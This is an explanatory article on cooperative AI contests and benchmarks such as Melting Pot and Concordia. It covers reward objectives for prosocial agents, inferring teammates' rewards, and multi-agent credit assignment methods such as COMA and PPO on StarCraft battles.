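# Cooperative AI contests and benchmarks: training language model agents to raise their teammates' rewards

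## What do cooperative AI contests test?

In a cooperative AI contest, researchers submit AI agents and the organisers place them in games with partners that other people built. In most of the games, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Everyone can gain if the players work together, but a single player can often gain a little more by leaving the work to the others. The contests are part of the field of cooperative AI, which studies how machines and people can improve their joint welfare.

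Two such contests ran at NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning. The Melting Pot contest of 2023 was for agents that learn by trial and error in small video-game worlds. The Concordia contest of 2024 was for agents built on language models, which talk and act in situations described in text. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, organised both contests with researchers from Google DeepMind and MIT, and researchers from UC Berkeley and University College London joined for the second.

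Under the rules in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* (2023) and its *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024), the organisers ranked submitted agents by their own returns (the points they collected), not by how well their partners did. The organisers chose games in which they intended a good score to require cooperation, so how well the rankings measure cooperation depends largely on whether the games do require it. Training an agent to raise its teammates' returns differs because the objective includes the other agents' points, and the trainer has to decide whose points count and by how much.

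### Agents that share a software project

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies two coding agents that work on the same codebase for different programmers. One programmer might ask for a new login page and the other for a faster database. Each agent sees only its own programmer's request and may not know that the other agent exists, but their edits have to work together.

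*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines an agent as anything that receives observations from an environment and sends actions back. For a coding agent, the observations are file contents and error messages, and the actions are edits and commands. A language model on its own only produces text, so engineers put it in a loop. In the loop that *AECP* (2026) describes for coding agents, the model selects an action, and the surrounding software executes it and returns the result as the next observation. This software, which also manages memory and prompts, is called a harness or scaffold. A language model agent is a model inside such a loop, able to observe, remember and act over many steps.

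The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. Legg and Hutter write it as π, a function that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and assigns a probability to each possible next action. They don't restrict what computes the function, so it could be a neural network or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

Reward is a number that the agent receives with each observation, indicating how good its current situation is. The coding agent might receive one point whenever another test of its programmer's feature passes. Legg and Hutter adopted reward because it lets a tester set a goal for an agent that may not understand language, much as a trainer teaches a dog with treats. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one complete run of the task. An agent that earns less reward early on can still end with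 a higher return. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 at every step with one that spends 80 steps exploring, at an average of 0.2, and earns 1.0 per step from then on. After 100 steps the first has 90 points and the second has 36, but after 1,000 steps the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Helping a teammate is often like this exploration. An hour spent explaining an interface earns no reward that day and may or may not earn some later.

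Most work on Melting Pot uses reinforcement learning, a family of training methods that adjust a policy so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely. In Concordia, entrants submitted only a scaffold around an unchanged language model, so the contest tested how people design agents more than how agents learn.

### Shared interests, free help and social dilemmas

When more than one agent works on a project, someone has to decide what each agent earns points for. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) classifies multi-agent situations by how the agents' interests relate. They range from pure common interest, where any gain for one agent comes with a gain for the others, to pure conflict, where any gain for one comes with a loss for another, as in chess. Everything between is a mixed-motive setting. Cooperation is impossible only under pure conflict,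 and the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two options contain some common interest. Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless found that around 10 to 15% of the citations of multi-agent work in machine learning papers were to situations of conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

The software project falls under pure common interest if both agents score a point only when the merged program passes every test. Neither can then profit from the other's failure, so what remains is the difficulty of coordinating, which is considerable. In *CooperBench*, Khatua and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents separate features to build in a shared project. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from 2025, succeeded in only 25% of cases, around 50% lower than a single agent that built both features alone. According to *AECP*,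 Khatua and colleagues attributed the failures to agents that ignored plans their partner had told them about, agents that failed to make changes they had promised, and pairs that never exchanged the information needed for a joint decision. The comparison with a single agent is useful because it separates the difficulty of the programming from the difficulty of working in a pair.

Suppose each agent earns points only for its own feature, and one has documentation that the other needs. Sending it does not change the sender's points. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) argue in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* that much everyday teamwork has this form, from adding missing context to a ticket to forwarding a message that unblocks a colleague. The agents' interests are not purely common, because only the recipient's points rise. A selfish agent has no reason to send the document or to withhold it,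 so what an agent does depends on whether it acts on an instruction to help the group. A tester can observe this directly, provided they can distinguish an agent that withholds help from one that is unable to give it. Yadav and colleagues separate the two by automating one side of the exchange at a time.

The third situation is the social dilemma, a mixed-motive setting in which each agent gains by not cooperating, but all end up worse off if none cooperates than if all do. Suppose the project's shared test suite keeps breaking. An agent that makes a repair loses 3 points of its own work, and each of the two agents gains 2 points' worth of saved time. If both make a repair, each ends with a net gain of 1 (2 + 2 − 3). If neither does, both stay at 0. If only one does, that agent ends at −1 and the other at +2. Whatever its teammate does, an agent ends with 1 point more if it doesn't make a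 repair. Taking the +2 without contributing is called free-riding. Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs the Prisoner's Dilemma.

An agent's results in one of these situations provide little evidence of how it would behave in the others. An agent that coordinates perfectly under a shared score has had no incentive to free-ride, so its record doesn't show what it would do if free-riding raised its own score. A failure in a social dilemma is ambiguous, because a selfish agent that understands the game and a well-meaning one that misreads it may both leave the suite broken. When helping doesn't lower an agent's own score, agents are still scored separately but have no incentive to free-ride, which is why Yadav and colleagues describe their test as one of cooperative alignment rather than strategic skill.

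The NeurIPS contests concentrate on mixed motives. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the usual argument for this emphasis, which is that real-world relationships almost always combine common and conflicting interests, and that the fully cooperative setting is a particularly easy case. The argument is sound about incentives, but the CooperBench figures suggest that coordination is difficult even when agents' interests fully align.

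### Cooperative intelligence

The contests' central concept comes from a general definition of intelligence. After surveying definitions that psychologists had proposed, Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, without listing faculties such as memory or planning, so one can measure it by results.

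Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) kept this form and made two additions in *Melting Pot Contest*, their report on the first contest. They define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and with many other agents. They define social welfare as the sum of all the players' returns. They acknowledge other measures, such as ones that give special weight to whoever is worst off, and say they chose the sum for simplicity.

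The definition excludes both an agent that gives everything away, because it does not achieve its own goals, and one that grows rich at its partners' expense, because it does not promote social welfare. The contest score measures only how well an agent achieves its own goals. The organisers consider social welfare earlier, when they select the games. The report on the second contest, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), calls a setting "cooperation-eliciting" when agents do well in it if and only if they take up the opportunities for mutual gain.

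A single round of the test-suite dilemma would fail this condition, since an agent always scores more by free-riding than by doing its share. Repetition and responsive partners can change that. Suppose the two agents face the same choice ten times and the teammate is a conditional cooperator, which makes a repair in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. An agent that always does its share collects 10 points over the ten rounds, while a free-rider collects 2 in the first round and nothing after it. An agent's own return is then a fair guide to whether it cooperated. But if the teammate makes repairs every round regardless of what the other agent does, the free-rider collects 20 points and the cooperator 10. The same scoring rule can reward opposite conduct with different partners, so the choice of partners matters as much as the choice of game.

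The organisers had a practical reason for not scoring all players' points together. The first contest drew on a set of games described in the technical report *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022). Some games in the set are pure conflict, so the total over all players is always zero. Agapiou and colleagues wanted one measure that worked for every game, so they chose the average return of the agents under test. They made the effect on the other players a secondary measure, which they recommend to anyone judging whether an agent is fit for practical use.

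### Familiar worlds, unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together adapt to each other's habits. For example, two coding agents might learn a convention in which the first always edits the shared interface file and the second waits. Either agent looks like an excellent teammate when paired with the other, but it may wait forever or overwrite its partner's work when paired with an agent that follows a different convention. Agapiou and colleagues warn that researchers who never test agents with new partners can mistake this mutual adaptation for progress.

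Melting Pot separates a game's environment from its players. The substrate is the game's rules and physical layout, the background population is the set of players that the organisers supply, and the focal agents are the agents under test. Researchers may train focal agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but those agents meet the background population only in the test. If they do well in training and badly in the test, the unfamiliar players are the most likely cause, because the substrate has stayed the same. Most earlier work on generalisation in reinforcement learning varied the physical surroundings instead, which shows how well an agent copes with a new map but very little about how it copes with new players.

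Agapiou and colleagues also base the design on a broader claim about human intelligence. They hold that human perception, memory and planning are unremarkable for a mammal of our size, and that people stand out for their social behavior, including persuasion, reciprocity, reputation and shared norms. One can accept the method while doubting this account, since the method assumes only that agents will meet partners their designers did not foresee.

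The number of agents of the same kind also matters. Trivedi and colleagues observe that one agent that takes too much from a shared resource may do no harm, but a group of them can be disastrous. Entrants to both contests therefore had to prepare for games in which copies of their agent could be either the majority or the minority.

Concordia also paired agents with unfamiliar partners, but in a less familiar world. Smith and colleagues changed the time and place of each story and the number of players between the development phase and the final evaluation. Entrants therefore designed their agents without knowing the final conditions, which the organisers called a veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls. This is closer to what a deployed assistant would face, but it makes a poor score harder to interpret, because either the new setting or the new partner could have caused it.

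### What the organisers wanted

Rakshit Trivedi of MIT and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind worked on both contests, as did Lewis Hammond and Jesse Clifton, who were then at the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation and Google DeepMind paid for the contests, with $10,000 in prizes each time and up to $50,000 in computing credits for entrants who lacked resources. Melting Pot's announced aims were to advance research on cooperation among learning agents, interest more researchers in it and build agreement on how to measure cooperation. In *The Concordia Contest*, the NeurIPS abstract of their proposal, the Concordia organisers also predicted that people would increasingly use personal language model agents, which would then have to deal with one another despite competing interests, differing values and misunderstandings.

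In *Concordia Contest* (2024), the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in retrospect that the second contest's main goal was to build a community of researchers. The secondary goal was to obtain agents that cooperate well, for use in a report on which designs work.

Trivedi and colleagues also warned that the ability to make credible commitments, which helps an agent keep a peace agreement, helps it just as much to make threats. They wanted, as far as possible, to advance skills that favour cooperation rather than general strategic ability.

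## Whose reward should a good teammate maximise?

To train a good teammate, an engineer has to choose a number for the training to increase. Suppose two agents work together, and let r₁ be the reward of the agent in training and r₂ the reward of its teammate. Four candidate objectives need only these two numbers:

- Own reward: r₁
- Own and others' reward: (1 − α)r₁ + αr₂
- Team reward: r₁ + r₂
- Others' reward alone: r₂

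The prosocial weight α is the share of the objective that consists of others' reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, call an agent selfish at α = 0, fully prosocial at 0.5 and selfless at 1. The other three objectives each correspond to a value of α. Own reward is α = 0, others' reward alone is α = 1, and team reward leads to the same choices as α = 0.5, because whatever maximises half the sum also maximises the sum.

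In larger groups, r₂ has to combine several teammates' rewards, and the engineer must choose between averaging and summing them. With five agents and an average, α = 0.5 gives the agent as much weight as its four teammates combined, and everyone counts equally only at α = 0.8. With a sum, everyone counts equally at α = 0.5, but the agent's own reward becomes a smaller part of the objective as the group grows. Peysakhovich and Lerer used an average in their five-player games.

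### How much weight makes an agent cooperate?

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect (refuse to cooperate). If only one defects, it earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. As in the test-suite dilemma, a selfish agent defects whatever its teammate does.

An agent with prosocial weight α maximises α times its teammate's reward plus 1 − α times its own. Against a cooperator, cooperation scores 3, because both agents earn 3, and defection scores 5(1 − α), because the teammate earns 0. Cooperation is therefore the better reply when α exceeds 0.4. Against a defector, cooperation scores 5α and defection scores 1, so cooperation is better when α exceeds 0.2. When α exceeds 0.4, cooperation is the better reply to either move, which makes it a dominant strategy.

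Both thresholds follow from one rule. If an act lowers the agent's reward by c and raises its teammate's by b, the agent does it when α exceeds c/(b + c). Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's reward by 2 and raises its teammate's by 3, so the threshold is 2/5. With a defector, the amounts are 1 and 4, so the threshold is 1/5. In the earlier example of the shared test suite, a repair lowers the agent's reward by a net 1 and raises its teammate's by 2, so the agent makes the repair if α is above 1/3, whatever the teammate does.

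When α is between 0.2 and 0.4, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. At α = 0.3, defecting against a cooperator scores 3.5 and cooperating scores 3, while cooperating with a defector scores 1.5 and defecting scores 1. If the agents settle into a steady pattern, one cooperates and the other defects. Together they earn 5, which is more than the 2 from mutual defection but less than the 6 from mutual cooperation. They also need some way to decide which one cooperates. This behaviour encourages free-riding, because an agent that defects gets its teammate to cooperate, while an agent that cooperates is met with defection.

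Several researchers have used such thresholds to measure how severe a dilemma is. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) uses the smallest share of social welfare that, when added to each player's payoff, makes some Nash equilibrium (an outcome in which no player gains by changing only its own move) also maximise social welfare. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) instead uses the largest share of their own reward that players can keep, exchanging the rest, before cooperation stops being dominant. That limit is 0.6 in the game above and 0.75 in the paper's own Prisoner's Dilemma, where the temptation to defect is weaker. The limit should fall as a game gains players. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games with many steps and puts the limit for n players between 1/n and 1. At 1/n everyone's objective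 is an equal share of the total, so no conflict of interest remains. An α chosen for one game can therefore easily be too low for another.

### A wasteful gift

Once α passes 0.4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, raising it further doesn't change how the agent plays. An agent that maximises the team's total reward and one that ignores its own reward both cooperate every time, so this game can't be used to distinguish them.

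An agent that cares too much about its teammate's reward will make wasteful gifts. Suppose an agent can spend three hours tidying a file to save its teammate one. The giver loses 3 and the receiver gains 1, so an agent that puts weight α on its teammate's reward and 1 − α on its own scores the gift at −3(1 − α) + α, or 4α − 3. It gives when α exceeds 0.75. If two pure altruists (α = 1) work together, both give, so each loses 3, receives 1 and ends at −2. Two selfish agents would keep their time and end at 0, as would two agents trained on team reward, because every gift lowers the total by 2.

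An agent that maximises its teammates' rewards instead of its own has a different aim from one that maximises social welfare, which also counts the agent's own reward. Psychologists distinguish these two aims in people. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) calls the wish to maximise collective welfare prosocial and the wish to maximise other people's benefit altruistic.

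With two agents, an agent with α = 0.5 makes a sacrifice exactly when its teammate gains more than it loses. Above 0.5 it also makes some sacrifices that lower the total reward, and below 0.5 it refuses some that would raise it. Peysakhovich and Lerer prefer weights of at most 0.5 because an agent with such a weight reduces its own payoff only when the total rises.

### For and against the weighted sums

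An agent that maximises its own reward needs no information about other agents' rewards, and its programmer knows whom it works for. It can learn to cooperate with teammates who return favours, as in the ten-round example with a conditional cooperator. But in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents earn a total of 2, instead of the 6 they would earn if both cooperated.

Even an engineer who cares only about their own agent's payoff can benefit from making it care somewhat about its teammate's. Suppose two coding agents could move to a better interface. They earn 2 each if both move, an agent that stays earns 1 regardless, and an agent that moves alone gets −2. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Both moving and both staying are stable outcomes, and a selfish agent moves only if it thinks its teammate is at least 75% likely to move. If the agent weighs both payoffs equally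 (α = 0.5), that threshold drops to 37.5%, because it now counts the harm that staying would do to a teammate who moves. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in two-player Stag Hunts, raising either agent's α widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up at the better outcome. However, in a five-player game whose payoff depended on whoever made the least effort, the agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

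An agent that values its partner's reward can be exploited. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with α = 0.5 cooperates every time with a selfish partner, earning 0 while the partner earns 5. More training on the same objective won't correct this, because their total reward is 5 when the agent cooperates and would be only 2 if it defected. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge the problem and suggest conditional strategies for such games. They add that an agent does better to play selfishly when its partner adapts too little to learn the cooperative move.

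Team reward removes the motive to free-ride, but it doesn't account for how the reward is divided. A total of 10 counts the same whether two agents earn 5 each or one takes everything. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace the sum of the agents' returns with the sum of their logarithms, which is known as proportional fairness. Maximising it is equivalent to maximising the product of the returns, so 4 and 4 (product 16) ranks above 9 and 1 (product 9), although the second pair has the larger sum. The ranking by logarithms also stays the same if one agent's rewards are rescaled, whereas a plain sum gives more weight to an agent whose programmer awards points in hundreds than to one whose programmer awards them in ones.

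Xu and colleagues compared the two objectives in Cleanup, a game from the Melting Pot set. Agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a nearby river. Seven agents trained on the plain sum levelled off at about 40 apples per episode, and two of them took nearly all of the apples. Seven agents trained on proportional fairness reached about 120 and shared them fairly evenly. When they varied how much each agent counted the others, the best result with their steadier algorithm came from counting each teammate 0.7 times as much as oneself, and the worst came from counting teammates and oneself equally.

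This is weaker evidence against social welfare as a goal than it looks. A harvest of 120 is also better than 40 when rewards are simply summed, so the sum-trained agents failed to find behaviour that would have scored higher on their own objective. That is a problem with the learning rather than the choice of objective. The experiment covers one game, and Xu and colleagues say that newer algorithms might improve the sum-trained agents' results.

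### Objectives that compare rewards

People often care about how their own reward compares with other people's, and two lines of work have built this into artificial agents. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, started from a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. For two agents it is

U₁ = r₁ − E · max(r₂ − r₁, 0) − G · max(r₁ − r₂, 0).

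The agent loses utility in proportion to the gap between the two rewards. E applies when it is behind and G when it is ahead, and Hughes and colleagues liken the two penalties to envy and guilt. In larger groups, the gaps are averaged over the other agents. Because rewards in a long game arrive at different times, Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards count for less and less.

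In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator now scores 5 − 5G, so the agent cooperates once G exceeds 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating scores −5E and defecting scores 1, so the agent defects however large E and G are. With G above 0.4, the agent therefore matches its teammate's move, whereas an agent with α = 0.3 plays the opposite move.

Hughes and colleagues tested the two penalties separately in groups of five. In Cleanup, only guilt worked. When all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them regularly cleaned the river and the group's total reward was large. Envy worked better in Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly as agents strip an area and never return once it is bare. Guilt helped only a little there, but a single envious agent could make the harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much. Each fine took 1 point from the sender and 50 from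 the target, so the group lost much of its gains to punishment.

Envy can also be destructive. In a smaller game, one player could press a button that removed the apples from a richer player's room. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples. An objective that penalises gaps between rewards can improve merely because the better-off agent becomes poorer, which cannot happen with a weighted sum of rewards whose weights are all positive.

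McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a different comparison, called social value orientation. They express the division of rewards as an angle, θ = arctan(r₂/r₁), with r₂ as the average reward of the other agents. The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets the same as the others and 90° if they get everything. Each agent has a target angle θ*, and its utility is

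U₁ = r₁ − w · |θ* − θ|,

where w sets how much a departure from the target matters. The angle depends only on proportions. Two agents that earn 1 each satisfy a 45° target as well as two that earn 3 each, so only the r₁ term favours the better outcome.

The table compares the choices that these objectives produce. The last column assumes that both agents have the same reward before the gift.

| Objective | Reply to a cooperator | Reply to a defector | Makes the wasteful gift? |
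|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Defect | Defect | No |
| Mixture with α = 0.3 | Defect | Cooperate | No |
| Team reward | Cooperate | Cooperate | No |
| Others' reward alone | Cooperate | Cooperate | Yes |
| Inequity aversion, G above 0.4 | Cooperate | Defect | No |
| 45° target, large w | Cooperate | Defect | No |

The last two objectives offer some protection against exploitation, but they leave mutual defection stable because two defectors earn equal rewards. The protection is also weaker in longer games with more players. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", since guilt produced cooperation in Cleanup only when most of the group had it. In a group of five, an agent that earns less than a free-rider may still earn more than another player, so the guilt penalty can keep it cleaning.

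McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. In Cleanup, populations in which every agent had an altruistic target of 90° earned 564 points per group on average, while those with targets of 0° or 45° earned roughly nothing. The altruists' rewards were very unequal, because most agents did the work while a few specialised in receiving the benefits, against their own target. An altruist needs somebody to accept its help, but no agent in these populations was meant to seek help. Mixed populations with an average target of 75° earned 1,939 points in Cleanup and shared them far more evenly. In a version of Harvest, the all-altruist populations earned more than the mixed ones (1,553 against 1,168), but again shared their rewards much less equally.

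McKee and colleagues connect this to an observation by the psychologists Kelley and Thibaut that when one person acts for the other's benefit, the other often does better by following their own interests than by being equally selfless. In the wasteful gift, for example, the receiver ends at +1 if it keeps its time and at −2 if it gives as well. The researchers chose w by testing altruistic populations, so the poor results at 0° and 45° may partly reflect a value of w that suited other agents.

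### When the teammate's reward is unknown

Every objective so far except own reward requires the agent to know r₂. In a simulation, the engineer can look it up. Outside a simulation, teammates may keep their rewards private, and a human colleague may be unable to state theirs as a number.

One answer is to infer the reward from behaviour. The difficulty is that an action can serve several purposes. An agent that repairs the shared test suite may need it for its own feature or may be helping its teammate. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate the two by assuming that each agent maximises

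R₁ = r₁ + λr₂,

where r₂ is again an average over the other agents. At λ = −1 a gain to the others counts as an equal loss. At 0 the agent is selfish, and at 1 it gives its own reward and the others' average the same weight. In a group of n agents, λ = n − 1 makes everyone's objective identical. For positive values, λ corresponds to α = λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 is α = 0.5 and no finite λ describes a pure altruist.

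Observing one fixed group is generally not enough to recover these quantities. If the repairer keeps repairing after it moves to a teammate who never uses the suite, it probably needs the suite itself. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that under idealised conditions, seeing each agent in two sufficiently different groups determines λ exactly and the agent's own reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the observed agents know one another's rewards, that each has the same λ towards everybody, and that each agent's own reward depends only on the situation and its own action. The first two assumptions will often fail in practice, because new colleagues don't know one another's goals and people are seldom equally generous to everyone.

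A helper that infers its teammate's rewards wrongly can harm that teammate. Villin and Dimitrakakis simulated a kitchen with three mildly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked each shift, and then replaced one chef with a helper that used the inferred rewards. The error in how well the remaining chef fared was 0.025 with data from all three pairings and 0.330 with the same amount of data from a single pairing, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. A rival method did worse still. Making a helper more altruistic when it relied on that method's estimates did not benefit the remaining chef and sometimes harmed them, because the method had not separated what the chefs wanted for themselves from their hostility to each other. The simulated chefs' behaviour followed the model used for inference, so these conditions were favourable.

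A helper can also try to keep its teammate's options open instead of guessing the goal. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) reward a helper for the number of different situations that another agent, the leader, can reach within n steps. They reason that having more options is useful for most goals. Since counting situations is impractical in large worlds, they also use entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each situation the leader might reach. Entropy is zero when only one future is possible and grows as the possible futures become more numerous and more evenly likely. In the larger experiments, they looked only one step ahead and measured the entropy of the leader's next action.

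The helpers did well despite their indirect objective. In one small world, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open for the leader. In a foraging game that required two agents to pick each apple, it did about as well as a helper trained on the leader's actual reward. In a game of tag, helpers that protected the leader's options were better at keeping it from being caught than helpers trained on its reward, possibly because the leader's options change at every step, while its penalty arrives only when a pursuer catches it. In both games, however, the researchers computed the helper's reward directly from the leader's policy, which nobody could do with a human teammate.

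The method can also fail. When the leader's apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor, a helper with a short horizon sometimes blocked the entrance because the leader had fewer options inside. A longer horizon prevented this, but Franzmeyer and colleagues state that they cannot strictly guarantee that such an objective raises the other agent's reward. The objective also leaves out the helper's own reward, so the helper would make the wasteful gift whenever it widened the leader's options.

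## Why is it hard to learn to raise another agent's reward?

Training agents on an objective doesn't ensure that they will learn to score well on it. Xu and colleagues' agents, for example, had poor harvests even though they were trained to maximise the sum of their rewards. One difficulty is that a shared reward carries little information about what any one agent did. The other is that an agent's partners change as they learn and differ from one another.

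### Credit for a shared reward

Much of the work on cooperative agents uses policy gradient methods, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the agent tries actions at random and adjusts its policy in small steps. In a game with a single step, the update to agent 1's policy is proportional to

R · ∇ log π₁(a₁), with R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N.

Here a₁ is the action the agent took, N is the size of the team, and ∇ log π₁(a₁) is the direction to move the policy's parameters to make a₁ more likely. Averaged over many episodes, these updates move the policy towards actions that raise the team reward R. In a longer episode, the algorithm computes the same product at each step, replacing R with the return from that step onwards, and adds up the results.

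In any single episode, most of R may have nothing to do with a₁. Suppose that each agent's reward has a variance of 1 across episodes, independently of the others, and that one agent can add 0.5 to the total by repairing the shared test suite. To learn this, the agent in effect compares its average reward signal in episodes with a repair to the average in episodes without one. With n episodes, half of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 2√(V/n), where V is the variance of the reward the agent sees. The effect of 0.5 is twice the standard error when n = 64V. If the agent sees only the reward that its repair affects, V = 1 and it needs 64 episodes. If it sees the total for a team of ten, V = 10, because the variances of independent rewards add up, and it needs 640 episodes.

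Assuming that the rewards are independent is fairly optimistic. If all ten rewards rise and fall together, the variance of the total is 100 and the agent needs 6,400 episodes. Delay also adds noise. If a repair's benefit arrives only 20 steps later, the return also includes 20 steps of random variation in everyone's rewards.

In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) measured how the variance of one agent's gradient estimate grows with the number of agents. They used a simple game in which agents spread demand over resources of different capacity and share the penalty for congestion. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. They describe this growth as almost linear, although the variance rose 640-fold while the team grew 300-fold.

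The variance of the gradient can understate the problem. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a game in which N agents each choose between two actions and rewards are rare. It shows that the chance of an update in the right direction falls exponentially with N, even though the variance of the gradient shrinks. If ten agents choose at random and earn a reward only when all ten choose correctly, 1,023 of every 1,024 episodes bring no reward, so the gradient estimates hardly vary because they are nearly always zero.

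### Comparing with what would have happened

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from R, which reduces the noise if b is chosen well. If b doesn't depend on the agent's own action, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because the average of b · ∇ log π₁(a₁) over the agent's actions is b times the gradient of the sum of their probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

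An ordinary baseline is the return the team can expect in the current situation. It takes out the luck of starting in an easy episode but not the effect of what teammates then happen to do. Difference rewards take out that effect as well. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write agent 1's difference reward as

D₁ = r(s, a) − r(s, a with a₁ replaced by c₁),

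where r is the team reward, s is the situation, a is the list of everybody's actions and c₁ is a default action, such as doing nothing. If the team earns 37 with agent 1's repair and would have earned 35 without it, the agent's difference reward is 2, however well or badly its teammates did. Nothing agent 1 does can alter the second term, so any action that raises D₁ raises the team reward too. When the team reward is a plain sum and the repair affects only one member, the other members' rewards cancel and the tenfold cost disappears.

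The engineer has to know what the team would have earned, which normally requires a simulator that can replay the same moment with one action changed. Somebody also has to pick the default action. Foerster and colleagues avoid both requirements in a method called COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). They train a critic, a neural network that estimates the team's return, written Q, from the situation and everyone's actions. The agent's action then earns

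A₁ = Q(s, a) − Σ π₁(a′) Q(s, a with a₁ replaced by a′),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to agent 1. Suppose the agent makes a repair with probability 0.25, and the critic estimates 37 with the repair and 35 without. The baseline is 0.25 × 37 + 0.75 × 35 = 35.5. A repair earns +1.5 and no repair earns −0.5. The critic needs to see everybody's actions, but only during training. Afterwards each agent acts on its own observations.

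Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the war game StarCraft, with one agent for each unit and one reward for the whole team. On four maps, COMA's counterfactual baseline raised the average win rate by 4 to 10 percentage points over a version with a similar critic and an ordinary baseline. With three soldiers on each side, COMA won 87% of battles and the other version won 83%, while agents that learned independently won at most 56%. On a map with two types of unit, COMA won 47% of battles on average, compared with 63% for a hand-written rule that told units to advance and concentrate their fire.

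The quality of the correction depends on the critic, which must estimate the results of actions that nobody took. Yang and Liu also point out that these credit assignment methods start from the shared return, so some noise still grows with team size. To address this, they add a signal from an engineering model of an efficient system, such as one with evenly loaded servers. The variance of that signal levelled off at about 2, and their agents learned quickly even in teams of 1,500. Few teams have such a model, and an agent helping a colleague with an unfamiliar program does not have one.

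A simpler remedy is to leave out rewards that the agent can't influence. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) removes terms that add noise to an agent's update but contribute nothing to it on average. For example, a coding agent's update could ignore the rewards of colleagues who never touch its files. But an engineer who excludes too many colleagues risks removing the agent's reward for helping one of them.

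### When plain team reward is enough

Agents trained on team reward alone did well on a popular set of StarCraft II battles, although the argument about noise suggests they should do badly. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained each agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard policy gradient algorithm. Each agent's critic received only that agent's observations, and the method did not estimate how much each agent had contributed. On three difficult maps, these independent PPO agents beat QMIX, a leading method that estimates the team's return by combining separate estimates for each agent.

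In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison and gave each method a similar amount of tuning. Independent PPO did at least as well as QMIX on most of the 23 maps. With six units against eight, independent PPO won 84% of battles and QMIX won 9%. When six units had to hold a corridor against twenty-four, independent PPO won 98% and QMIX won 84%. A version of PPO whose critic received information about the whole battlefield did about as well as the independent one. Neither study ran COMA, but Yu and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which QMIX clearly beat COMA.

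In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could observe only the time and their own identity number, so they could do little more than replay a memorised sequence of moves. These agents won often on many maps, which supports the objection that the battles were too predictable to test teamwork. But they failed completely on four maps, including all three where Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported the clearest wins over QMIX, so memorisation can't explain those wins.

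Two features of the training probably helped. All the agents shared one neural network, so an episode with ten agents gave that network ten agents' worth of experience. If the agents face similar choices, this can offset much of the extra noise. PPO also uses clipping, which limits how far a single batch of episodes can change an action's probability. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed clipping, the agents did poorly on all six maps they tried, and lowering the learning rate didn't make up for it.

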